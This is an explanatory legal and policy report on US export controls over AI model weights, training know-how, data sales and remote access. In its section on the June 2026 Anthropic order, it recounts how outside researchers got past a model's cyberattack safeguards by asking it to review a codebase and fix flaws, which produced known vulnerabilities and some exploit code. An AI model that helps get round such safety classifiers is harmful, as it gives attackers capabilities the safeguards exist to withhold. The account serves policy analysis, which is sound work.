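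BIS gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10²⁵ in the rule's introductory explanation, but the entry itself has 2.5 × 10²⁵. The difference does not affect this example, and it would have mattered only while matching the best open model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### Weights trained abroad

A control on American weights alone would have encouraged developers to train elsewhere. BIS therefore added a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to things made abroad with American technology. The rule treated a data centre as a plant and its chips as major components of that plant. If the chips were subject to the EAR and on the list of advanced computing items, any weights they produced that met the terms of 4E091 were also subject to the EAR, wherever the developer sent them. The rule could cover weights trained on foreign-made chips because BIS already claimed jurisdiction over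 many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

An Indian company that trained a large closed model in Mumbai on such chips would therefore have needed a US licence to send the weights to its own office in Brazil, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. A French company could generally have used the licence exception for partners. Neither company could have avoided the rule by using other hardware to fine-tune the weights or quantize them (store each one less precisely to save space), because BIS specified that foreign weights remained covered after either step.

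BIS also warned American cloud companies about customers who trained models inside the United States. If a customer's parent company was headquartered outside the favoured countries, helping the customer train a controlled model was a "red flag", a sign that a violation might follow. The cloud company was to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the cloud company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that one was necessary.

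This rule covered only items that met the terms of 4E091, so it would not have applied to a training method discovered in the same Mumbai data centre. The new provision would not have required the company to get a US licence before sending a full account of the method to Brazil or China.

### Why the training methods stayed off the list

BIS could restrict a model without restricting the knowledge of how to make it because it put weights in product group E, for technology, instead of group D, for software. The general technology entry in the same category, ECCN 4E001, covers know-how for developing or producing the listed computers and software in groups A and D, but not know-how for developing other technology in group E. If BIS had listed weights as software, 4E001 would probably have covered any know-how "required" to develop them, unless BIS had written an exception. Under the rule as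 written, a lab's secret method for training a model remained EAR99, even if the model was ten times above the threshold.

In the same rule, BIS went further for chips than for models, extending the worldwide licence requirement to the most advanced AI chips and the technology for developing and producing them. An equivalent control for models would have covered unpublished training algorithms and data recipes.

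The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) singled out weights because, it argued, developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and outsiders can reverse-engineer the rest more easily than they can train new weights. A hostile state that obtained the architecture and code could not use the model without its weights, and could not train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips. In effect, BIS was relying on its chip controls to make the other parts of a model useless to an adversary.

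That reasoning is fairly convincing for a standard network design. It is weaker for the secret methods that the leading labs compete on, and BIS did not discuss data recipes or reinforcement-learning methods separately. Elsewhere in the same document, BIS attributed the lead of closed models over open ones partly to "proprietary algorithmic advances", which let their developers get more ability out of the same computing power. A stolen method that halves the computation needed for a given level of ability helps a rival as much as doubling its supply of chips. Chinese companies had some advanced chips but fewer than they wanted, so they had good reason to want such methods.

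Better training methods would also have made the threshold less effective. BIS claimed only that ability rises with computation "given a fixed model architecture". A foreign lab that learned to train more efficiently could have used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model as capable as a controlled one, and the entry would not have applied to it.

Still, there were practical reasons not to extend the controls from weights to training methods, though these may not have been BIS's reasons. A company can identify and secure a file of weights, and can estimate how many operations went into producing it. A training method has no clear boundary, so officials would have struggled to apply the "required" test to it, and everyday conversations between engineers could have needed licences.

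The rule did not apply to published papers, which the EAR already exclude. BIS relied on these papers, because its moving threshold assumed that officials could find out how efficiently the best published methods would train a model.

### Foreign employees

BIS classified model weights as technology, so showing them to a foreign colleague in San Francisco could count as a deemed export. Without an exclusion, the worldwide licence requirement would have applied to every foreign engineer with access to the weights at an American lab, whether from China or Canada.

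BIS wrote the exclusion into the licence requirement itself. In the text AGORA reproduces, the requirement does not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports to "permanent regular employees" of a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners. The text uses an older EAR definition of such employees, which includes people employed for at least a year and some long-term contract workers.

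The exclusion depended on where the employer was headquartered and did not mention the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American lab, or of a British company's London office, could work with controlled weights without a licence. A Chinese citizen working for a Chinese company's California subsidiary needed one. On its face, the text also required a licence for a student from China who was visiting an American lab for the summer, and for an outside specialist whom the lab had hired for a month to test its model.

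The exclusion applied only to the new worldwide requirement. BIS also controlled 4E091 under its older anti-terrorism rules for Iran, Syria and North Korea, so an Iranian engineer at an American lab would apparently still have needed a licence.

BIS gave no reason for the exclusion. Its introductory explanation mentions it in one sentence and describes the group more loosely, as "persons employed by" such companies. As with intrusion software in 2021 and AI chips in 2022, BIS restricted what companies could send abroad while sparing most of the foreign staff who worked on the technology at home. Labs could keep hiring from abroad without waiting for BIS. But a permanent employee who meant to steal the weights faced no nationality check under the rule, and the government had to rely on the company's own security.

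### Objections and the decision not to enforce the rule

The weights control was a small part of a rule that mainly affected the trade in chips, and the chip provisions help explain why the rule had so many opponents. The list of 18 partners included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were treated like most of the world, with a cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance" per country through 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

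To qualify for BIS's most generous authorisation, a cloud company headquartered in the United States had to keep at least half of its AI computing power there. It could place no more than a quarter in countries outside the favoured group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those countries.

According to Morrison Foerster, industry and US partners and allies protested against the rule before the administration gave way. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and that it had told its officials not to enforce it. It said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI innovation and to "maintain global AI dominance". According to GAO, Commerce also argued that the rule would have severely harmed industry and American interests. None of the reasons GAO reports is specific to model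 weights. In the same announcement, Commerce introduced three guidance documents, including one on AI training.

BIS made the best case for the rule under Biden. Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was necessary, so a control limited to China was easy to get around. Worldwide licensing would have let officials see where large clusters were going. The caps were also meant to slow the spread of computing power without stopping it. For companies with national approval, BIS set the caps about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need, to give governments time to understand each generation of models before the means of training it spread.

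Both administrations wanted the US to lead in AI, but they disagreed about how other countries would respond to limits. The rule would have strengthened US control over where advanced models were trained if countries outside the favoured group accepted American security conditions in return for more chips, but American companies would have lost sales and influence if those countries turned to other suppliers. The limits never took effect, so it is not known how those countries would have responded.

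The objection about lost sales is less persuasive for weights, because most foreign customers of a closed model only want to use it and could have kept doing so through an API. The weight controls would mainly have burdened foreign developers who trained their own large closed models on chips under US jurisdiction, and labs that wanted to store weights with foreign partners.

### Eighteen months on the books

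A press release cannot delete a rule, so ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations, along with the licence requirement and the exclusion for employees. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS promised to formalise the rescission in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its regulations, and to issue a replacement later. Commerce was inconsistent about what it had done, writing on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission and in the PDF linked from that page that it had "initiated" one.

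In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and lets Congress reject them through a fast procedure. Commerce replied in January 2026 that it had only begun to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and had informed the public about its use of enforcement discretion.

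In its decision of 12 May 2026, GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet final and that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until Commerce completed it. But GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone, so it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

Commerce had compared its action to a 2018 Justice Department memorandum that ordered prosecutors to pursue everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO had found that memorandum exempt because it changed how the department used its prosecutors without changing people's legal rights and duties. GAO considered Commerce's action closer to a credit union regulator's decision to stop requiring certain institutions to report overdraft fee income. Commerce had likewise lifted duties from the companies it regulated. It had also weakened its argument by telling GAO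 that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

The decision did not lead BIS to start enforcing the rule, but it left companies to judge the risk of ignoring the rule for themselves, as the law firm Pillsbury observed. A lab that sent controlled weights to a customer in India without a licence would have broken the regulations as written, relying on an official promise of non-enforcement that a later administration might not have felt bound by. When the government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the regulations still contained an entry for the weights of large closed models, but BIS was declining to enforce it.

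That ended on 19 November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded the old rule in its new rule on remote access to chips and said it had never enforced the old one. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed 4E091 and several of the 2025 licence exceptions but kept a few provisions on chips, including an exception for manufacturers and the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items. The separate product rule for weights depended on 4E091, so it no longer applies to anything.

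BIS issued the new rule as an interim final rule, so it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule. For now, a lab's unpublished weights are normally classified as EAR99, as is the training recipe that produced them.

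## US controls on assistance, training data and research collaboration

An American lab can usually explain an unlisted training method to a Chinese citizen without a licence. But if the person explaining it knows that it will help a foreign weapons or military-intelligence project, BIS restricts the help itself, even if no item on the control list is transferred. BIS set out how this applies to AI in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued on 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

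### The May 2025 policy statement

BIS had concluded that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence work and weapons of mass destruction in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. It listed three activities that may need a licence:

- exporting advanced chips, or transferring them within a country, to a company that will use them to train models for a customer headquartered in one of those places
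- giving chips that a data-centre company already holds a new user or a new use, if the purpose is to train models for such a customer
- providing support as a US person, or performing any contract, service or employment, that will or may assist the training of models for such a customer

Of the three items, only the one on US persons matters for know-how, because it does not mention chips. BIS requires a licence under any of the three only when there is "knowledge" that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. Without that condition, the item on US persons would cover every American who helps a Chinese company build a chatbot.

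The weapons covered are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard, which is a small part of any army. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out. BIS warned companies not to "self-blind", so an engineer is not protected by never asking who the customer is.

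In the statement, BIS described what its existing regulations might already require and created no new rule. It also warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if they had broken no US law.

### An engineer who advises a Chinese lab

Section 744.6 of the EAR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, originally dealt with weapons of mass destruction. BIS added military intelligence in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). As the section uses the term, "support" includes performing any contract, service or employment that a person knows may assist or benefit one of the restricted uses.

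Suppose an American engineer consulting for an AI lab in Hangzhou tells its staff over video calls how to keep a reinforcement-learning run from collapsing, drawing on general experience rather than a former employer's secrets. If the lab is building a shopping assistant and she has no reason to suspect anything else, she needs no licence. If she knows that the lab is training the model for an intelligence unit of the Chinese army, she needs one, and BIS will presume that it should refuse the application.

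As the regulation is written, she would need the licence even if she only explained published papers. The exemption for published information and fundamental research applies only to a separate set of restrictions on chipmaking, and BIS wrote that it does not limit the general ban on support. A court might well hesitate to punish someone for explaining a public paper, but a lawyer could not simply tell her that published material is safe, as it would be under the deemed-export rule.

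Whether the ban on support applies also depends on the engineer's own status. A Chinese researcher on a visa in San Francisco counts as a US person, so she could not give the same advice from there. If she moves home to Hangzhou, she is no longer a US person and the ban no longer applies to her, although her former employer's unpublished recipes remain subject to the EAR. An American citizen who moves to Hangzhou remains a US person and is still covered. The ban therefore does not cover Chinese researchers who have returned home, who are probably a larger worry than American emigrants.

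The restriction on US persons' support for military intelligence also leaves out most of the Chinese military. For example, a lab that trains a model to manage the army's supply depots is not clearly serving military intelligence. In July 2024, BIS proposed extending the restrictions on US persons to cover ordinary military users, military production and civilian intelligence agencies, in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). Congress had already given BIS authority over Americans' dealings with foreign military, security and intelligence services. The regulation in force in August 2026 did not include the proposed change.

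The knowledge test is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Many leading Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so an army intelligence unit can download them like anyone else. A strict official could say that an engineer who helps such a lab "knows" she may be assisting military intelligence, because the probability is high. That reading would turn a narrow rule into a ban on working for almost any leading Chinese lab, which goes further than the May 2025 statement.

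BIS could settle the matter by notice. Section 744.6 lets it inform US persons, individually or as a group, that an activity needs a licence because it "could involve" restricted support. BIS did this for chipmaking in October 2022, when it announced that certain work for Chinese plants making advanced chips could involve support for weapons of mass destruction, so nobody had to prove a weapons link in the particular case. Within days, ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. BIS later exempted individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries.

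A similar notice on AI training could name particular Chinese labs or cover any training run in China above a certain size. BIS would need to word it differently from the chip provisions, which concern shipping and servicing equipment and would not clearly cover advice.

### Bills on research and AI systems

Congress has considered going further. On 29 January 2025, days after a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would ban importing AI technology and intellectual property from China and exporting them there. It would also forbid US persons to do AI research and development in China, or with or for Chinese organisations that the bill treats as a concern, and would bar investment in such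 work.

Hawley's bill drops the two conditions that keep section 744.6 narrow, which are that the support serves a weapons or intelligence purpose and that the person giving it knows this. Under the bill, an American professor who spent a sabbatical in Beijing working on a paper for open publication would apparently break the law, although the EAR do not restrict that kind of research.

The ENFORCE Act of 2024 took a more selective approach. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in May 2024. The committee approved it that month, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. According to City Journal's *Keeping American AI on the Cutting Edge*, which supports the bill, it would have given BIS explicit authority over AI systems, the technical secrets involved in creating them, and cloud access. It would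 have applied only to models that pose serious risks, for example by helping to make biological weapons, enabling advanced cyberattacks or evading human control.

Those technical secrets are training know-how. BIS can already add technology to its control list, so the bill would mainly have removed doubts about whether BIS could do so for AI. It would not have given officials a way to distinguish a dangerous model's secrets from those of a harmless one.

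### Renting computers and renting expertise

A Chinese company can also get American help by renting access to computers. BIS has long held that a company is not exporting anything when it lets a foreign customer use its computers over the internet. It took this position in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese lab could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy.

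Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) in April 2025 to change this. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS license remote access to controlled items and punish violations, much as it does for exports. BIS could act where use of the item might pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee. FDD Action, an advocacy group, was still urging senators to act in late June (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill will lapse if it has not become law by the end of this Congress in early January 2027.

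The Senate has a narrower version, S. 3519. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares the two versions. The Senate text covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure, on which customers install and run their own software. IAPS wants to add managed platforms, on which the provider's software handles much of the training.

A customer of a managed platform might upload its data and let the provider's software choose the settings, spread the work across the chips and restart it after a fault. The customer benefits from the provider's expertise without learning it. The Senate text would not restrict that service, even though it may be worth more to an inexperienced lab than the chips alone.

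The House text appears to go further and cover finished software that customers use online, including AI models. IAPS sees an opportunity for Congress to define what BIS may control, but warns that a very broad law would give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software services. BIS had by then told Anthropic to get a licence before foreign nationals received two of its models, relying on the same military-intelligence controls that limit US-person support. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that if BIS can already regulate remote access, its jurisdiction would extend to many activities that export controls have historically excluded.

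BIS acted on rented computing without waiting for Congress. Its rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Networked data centres that work as a unit count together towards the threshold.

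BIS attached the condition to the chips rather than declaring that renting out a computer is an export. If a data centre in Brazil bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese lab, the change of use is a transfer that needs a licence. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

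The rule does not cover advice on how to train a model, so an engineer at the Brazilian centre would not need a licence under the rule to tell a Chinese customer why its training run keeps failing. BIS lists "algorithmic theft" among the dangers of letting embargoed countries run advanced models, but this rule protects algorithms only by withholding computing power.

### Training data made to order

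American companies also sell training material to Chinese labs. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, Dagher (2026) argues that the government should stop these sales. AI labs used to collect most of their data from the internet. They now also pay firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor to create data, for example by hiring experts to write out their reasoning step by step. The same industry builds environments for reinforcement learning, such as simulated workplaces where labs can train a model.

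Training environments contain know-how as well as data. Their designers decide which tasks will teach a model something and how to score them so that the model cannot cheat, and a lab that buys an environment gets the benefit of those decisions. An unpublished environment made in the United States would normally be EAR99, like a training recipe, and its maker could sell it to an ordinary commercial lab in Beijing without a licence.

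Dagher's "existing law" is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a President restrict dealings with foreign countries after declaring a national emergency. The Justice Department already uses it to restrict sales of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as health and location records, to China and other countries of concern. That programme does not cover expert-written reasoning or simulated workplaces, and the government has no other rule in place that could stop their sale. Dagher therefore wants a new executive order and a new Justice Department rule that would prohibit or restrict "covered AI development services" for listed AI developers. Neither would require Congress to act.

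The word "services" is there because a part of IEEPA known as the Berman Amendment forbids the President to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films, even indirectly. In 2020, two federal courts relied on the amendment to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. Dagher would limit the rule to data that a provider builds to a customer's specification, and exclude open-source environments and datasets available to the general public.

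Restricting only data made to order is sensible, because the Treasury has long read the Berman Amendment as protecting only works that already exist when the parties make their deal, so custom data would fall outside its protection. But a provider could get around such a rule by building a standard set of 500 simulated office tasks and offering it to every lab at the same price. If "available to the general public" includes anyone who can pay, a Chinese lab could buy the standard set and lose only the customisation. A rule that also covered catalogue sales would prevent this, but it would restrict existing works and so be much easier to challenge in court.

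Dagher answers the objection that data is hard to control by arguing that data providers have a handful of well-known customers, whereas a chatbot company has millions. Whistleblowers who report IEEPA violations can collect bounties of 10 to 30 per cent from a $300 million fund, and the large data firms each employ tens of thousands of contractors who might notice a violation. He accepts that some data will still reach China, as some chips do, but thinks raising the cost is worthwhile.

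Dagher would build on the existing rule on personal data, but an earlier analysis in Lawfare found gaps in that rule. A buyer can pose as an American company, a foreign firm outside China can resell what it bought, and a large buyer can split its order into many small ones. Splitting orders would matter less for training data if the new rule banned sales of any size. A false identity would also be harder to maintain, because a lab that orders a custom environment has to discuss in detail what its model should learn. Resale would remain a serious gap, because a lab in a third country could order an environment, use it, and pass a perfect copy to Beijing, whereas the records that data brokers sell go out of date.

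A ban would also do little if Chinese labs could buy equally good data elsewhere. The work depends mostly on recruiting experts and writing good tasks, and a company in Singapore or Shenzhen can hire doctors and programmers too. American providers may be better at it for now because they have learned from the leading American labs what works. That experience is the best reason to restrict them, but any advantage it gives them is likely to shrink each year as others gain experience. Christensen (2026) reported in October, in *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China*, that concern about the trade had spread beyond Lawfare.

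### Controlling conduct instead of information

All these measures regulate a relationship, such as a consulting contract or a custom order. Officials therefore avoid the hardest part of listing know-how, which is deciding which of a lab's methods is "peculiarly responsible" for a model's ability. They have to establish who is getting help and, under the present rules, for what purpose. In a related criticism, Just Security argues that the existing framework fits AI systems poorly because regulators designed it for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties.

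Conduct also leaves better evidence than a private conversation, because a consulting job usually comes with a contract, invoices and payments. Controlling conduct leaves most of the conversations that worried Google's lawyers in 2015 unrestricted. Chinese employees of an American lab can keep learning about its methods, because their work benefits the lab rather than a foreign army.

The approach has some support in First Amendment law. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups expert advice, even when the advice was only speech and had a peaceful purpose. The Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently of the groups. Cremean argues that courts also tend to uphold agencies' export decisions. A ban on advising a named Chinese intelligence unit would probably survive on this reasoning, but a ban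 on all joint AI research with China would be much harder to compare to the one in *Holder*.

The main weakness of a purpose test is that someone has to know what the help is for. A Chinese lab with a secret military contract will not mention it to an American consultant, and most of its work may be commercial. BIS can drop the test, as it did for chipmaking, but each step in that direction brings the rule closer to Hawley's bill, which would harm open science. Americans would bear part of that harm, since the best open-weight models now come from China and Americans can learn from their developers.

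Providers may not know who their customers are. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes a network of resellers who illegally sell China access to the top American models. A provider that sees only the reseller's account has little reason to suspect that the actual customer is a restricted organisation.

To control conduct, the US government must also say which conduct is wrong, and it has not done so consistently. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (2026), Klaassen objects that the government calls it fair use when American labs train on the world's writing, but a "malicious attack" when Chinese labs train on the answers of American models. The cases differ in that a customer who distils a model may be breaking a contract and using false accounts. But a rule based on that difference would punish fraud and breach of contract, and would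 apply equally to American companies.

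## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

When BIS put model weights on its control list in January 2025, it left foreign customers free to use the same models over the internet. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, including the foreign engineers on its own staff, use its two newest models. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, and the department withdrew the requirement 18 days after imposing it.

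### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it for defensive security work.

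Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The government's order came at the end of a 24-hour scramble that began with Amazon's discovery, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

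The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, as an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that the order covered any location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that people sign up with little more than an email address, and that location checks cannot screen out a foreign engineer in San Francisco. By midnight, Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing them, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

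In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

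### Two accounts of the bypass

The government made its case mainly through David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares his account with Anthropic's. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's complaint that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had damaged the government's trust.

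Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. According to the statement, the letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

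Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

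Anthropic had an obvious stake in these results, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code. But the comparison is specific, and the government has published nothing to contradict it. According to R Street, a security researcher who reviewed the findings told reporters that they showed only the sort of questions defenders normally ask. The technique in Amazon's report probably gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

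Officials could still reasonably have worried on that Friday afternoon that a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards might be the first sign of a larger one, since Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, although no tester had yet found one.

That worry is a better argument for pausing the model than for a rule about nationality. The letter, read literally, let any American keep using the bypass, and R Street notes that it did not stop an American from forwarding the answers abroad. *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), by the news agency ANI, reports that Sacks said the aim was to make Anthropic fix the problem. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, the licence requirement worked as a product recall, whether or not officials foresaw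 this.

### The legal grounds in the letter

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cited two legal grounds, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR.

The ECRA section lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required, so Lutnick's choice of a letter is easy to defend. The order itself is harder to defend, because Congress meant these controls for technologies that the government has already identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. Officials also have to consider how far other countries have developed the technology. Nothing on the public record shows that they had done this for the two models, which were three days old. If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese model could do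 what Amazon's report described, which would have weakened the case for controls. The case would have been stronger for the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The department also had to treat the models as technology. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time it had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word was not written with AI in mind. The department also did not specify in its letter which product anyone would develop, produce or use with the help of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The objection that the models do not fit the definition probably would not defeat the order on its own, because a model includes its weights, which fit the definition well. But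 by naming the model instead of the weights, the department made it easier to argue that a person who uses the model has received it.

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing such a risk. However, the letter covered every foreign person worldwide, including Canadians and Britons, and did not say which military-intelligence use the models would serve.

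The government's best reply is that the section also covers diversion, when an item reaches a restricted user through someone else. Resellers supply Chinese customers with access to American models, so an account registered in Toronto may belong to somebody in Shanghai. But so may an account registered in Texas, and the letter did not cover those. The section could plausibly support an order covering customers in the listed countries and the resellers that serve them, but it is a weak basis for stopping a Canadian programmer from using Fable 5.

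Commerce had few better options. The control list still had an entry for model weights, although the Harvard Law Review essay dismisses the list on the ground that the Trump administration had already rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry would not have helped much, because it exempted permanent employees and put no new limit on API access. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, but sanctions under IEEPA are subject to the Berman Amendment, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

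### Whether a model's answer is an export

Suppose a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract and gets an answer back. The model stays on the server, and the customer sees neither its weights nor its source code. On either legal ground, the department can require a licence for this exchange only if it counts as an export.

BIS's own statements mostly suggest that remote use of a model is not an export. BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 it did not count remote use of software as an export, as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website in late June 2026. An agency can reverse such opinions, but courts usually expect it to say so and explain why. The letter to Anthropic was an odd place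 to do that, since at first only Anthropic was meant to see it.

Congress seems to have read the law the same way. The House would have had little reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act if BIS could already require licenses for access over the internet.

The Harvard essay also compares a chatbot's answers with object code, the machine-readable form of ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it, slowly and imperfectly, to something like the source. A chatbot's answers reveal even less about how the program works, so it would be strange to treat them more strictly. However, the comparison applies only to people inside the country. Sending object code abroad is an ordinary export, so for the customer in Toronto, Anthropic would have to argue that it sent no part of the model at all.

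The government's most interesting counterargument is based on distillation. If a rival lab can train its own model on millions of Fable 5's answers, selling access may transfer much of the model's ability even though the weights never move. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese labs do this. The Harvard essay argues in reply that a theoretical possibility of extraction is not a release, citing the treatment of object code.

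That reply works for the customer with the contract, because a rival would learn almost nothing from so few questions. It is less convincing for a network of accounts that together send millions of carefully chosen questions. The people running those accounts are collecting training material, and with enough answers the extraction becomes real. BIS could write a rule for that kind of bulk use. Its AI Diffusion Rule had dealt with distillation only by controlling the resulting weights. A ban on every foreign user is far broader than the problem requires, since most of them will never train a model.

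Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answer can itself be technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use something that the EAR control. The user plainly receives the answer, so there is a release whether or not the user has received the model. If a foreign user asks for help building a tool for breaking into computers and gets working instructions, Anthropic may have exported controlled technology, just as an engineer who emailed those instructions would have.

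This theory is probably the soundest for answers that are actually dangerous. BIS already controls know-how for developing intrusion software, except when people exchange it to report vulnerabilities. That exception might cover an answer that helps a program's owner report a flaw, while an answer that helps a stranger break in might need a licence. Information that is already published would also stay outside the EAR, whoever wrote the answer.

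But the theory does not fit the letter of 12 June, which applied the requirement to the two models by name and did not mention their answers or the products those answers might help someone build. Rozenshtein argues that to defend a ban on all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from getting out. The legal question then depends on the disputed facts about the bypass, and Anthropic has produced more evidence on those facts.

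### Anthropic's foreign staff

Most of these difficulties disappear when the foreign person is an engineer who handles the weights. If a Canadian on a work visa receives a copy of Fable 5's weights in San Francisco, she has the item itself, and BIS treats the transfer as an export to Canada. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both regard control of the weights as the better fit with the law. Such control is also easier to carry out, because a lab knows who its employees are and has to check that they may work in the United States, but it knows little about a customer who signs up with an email address.

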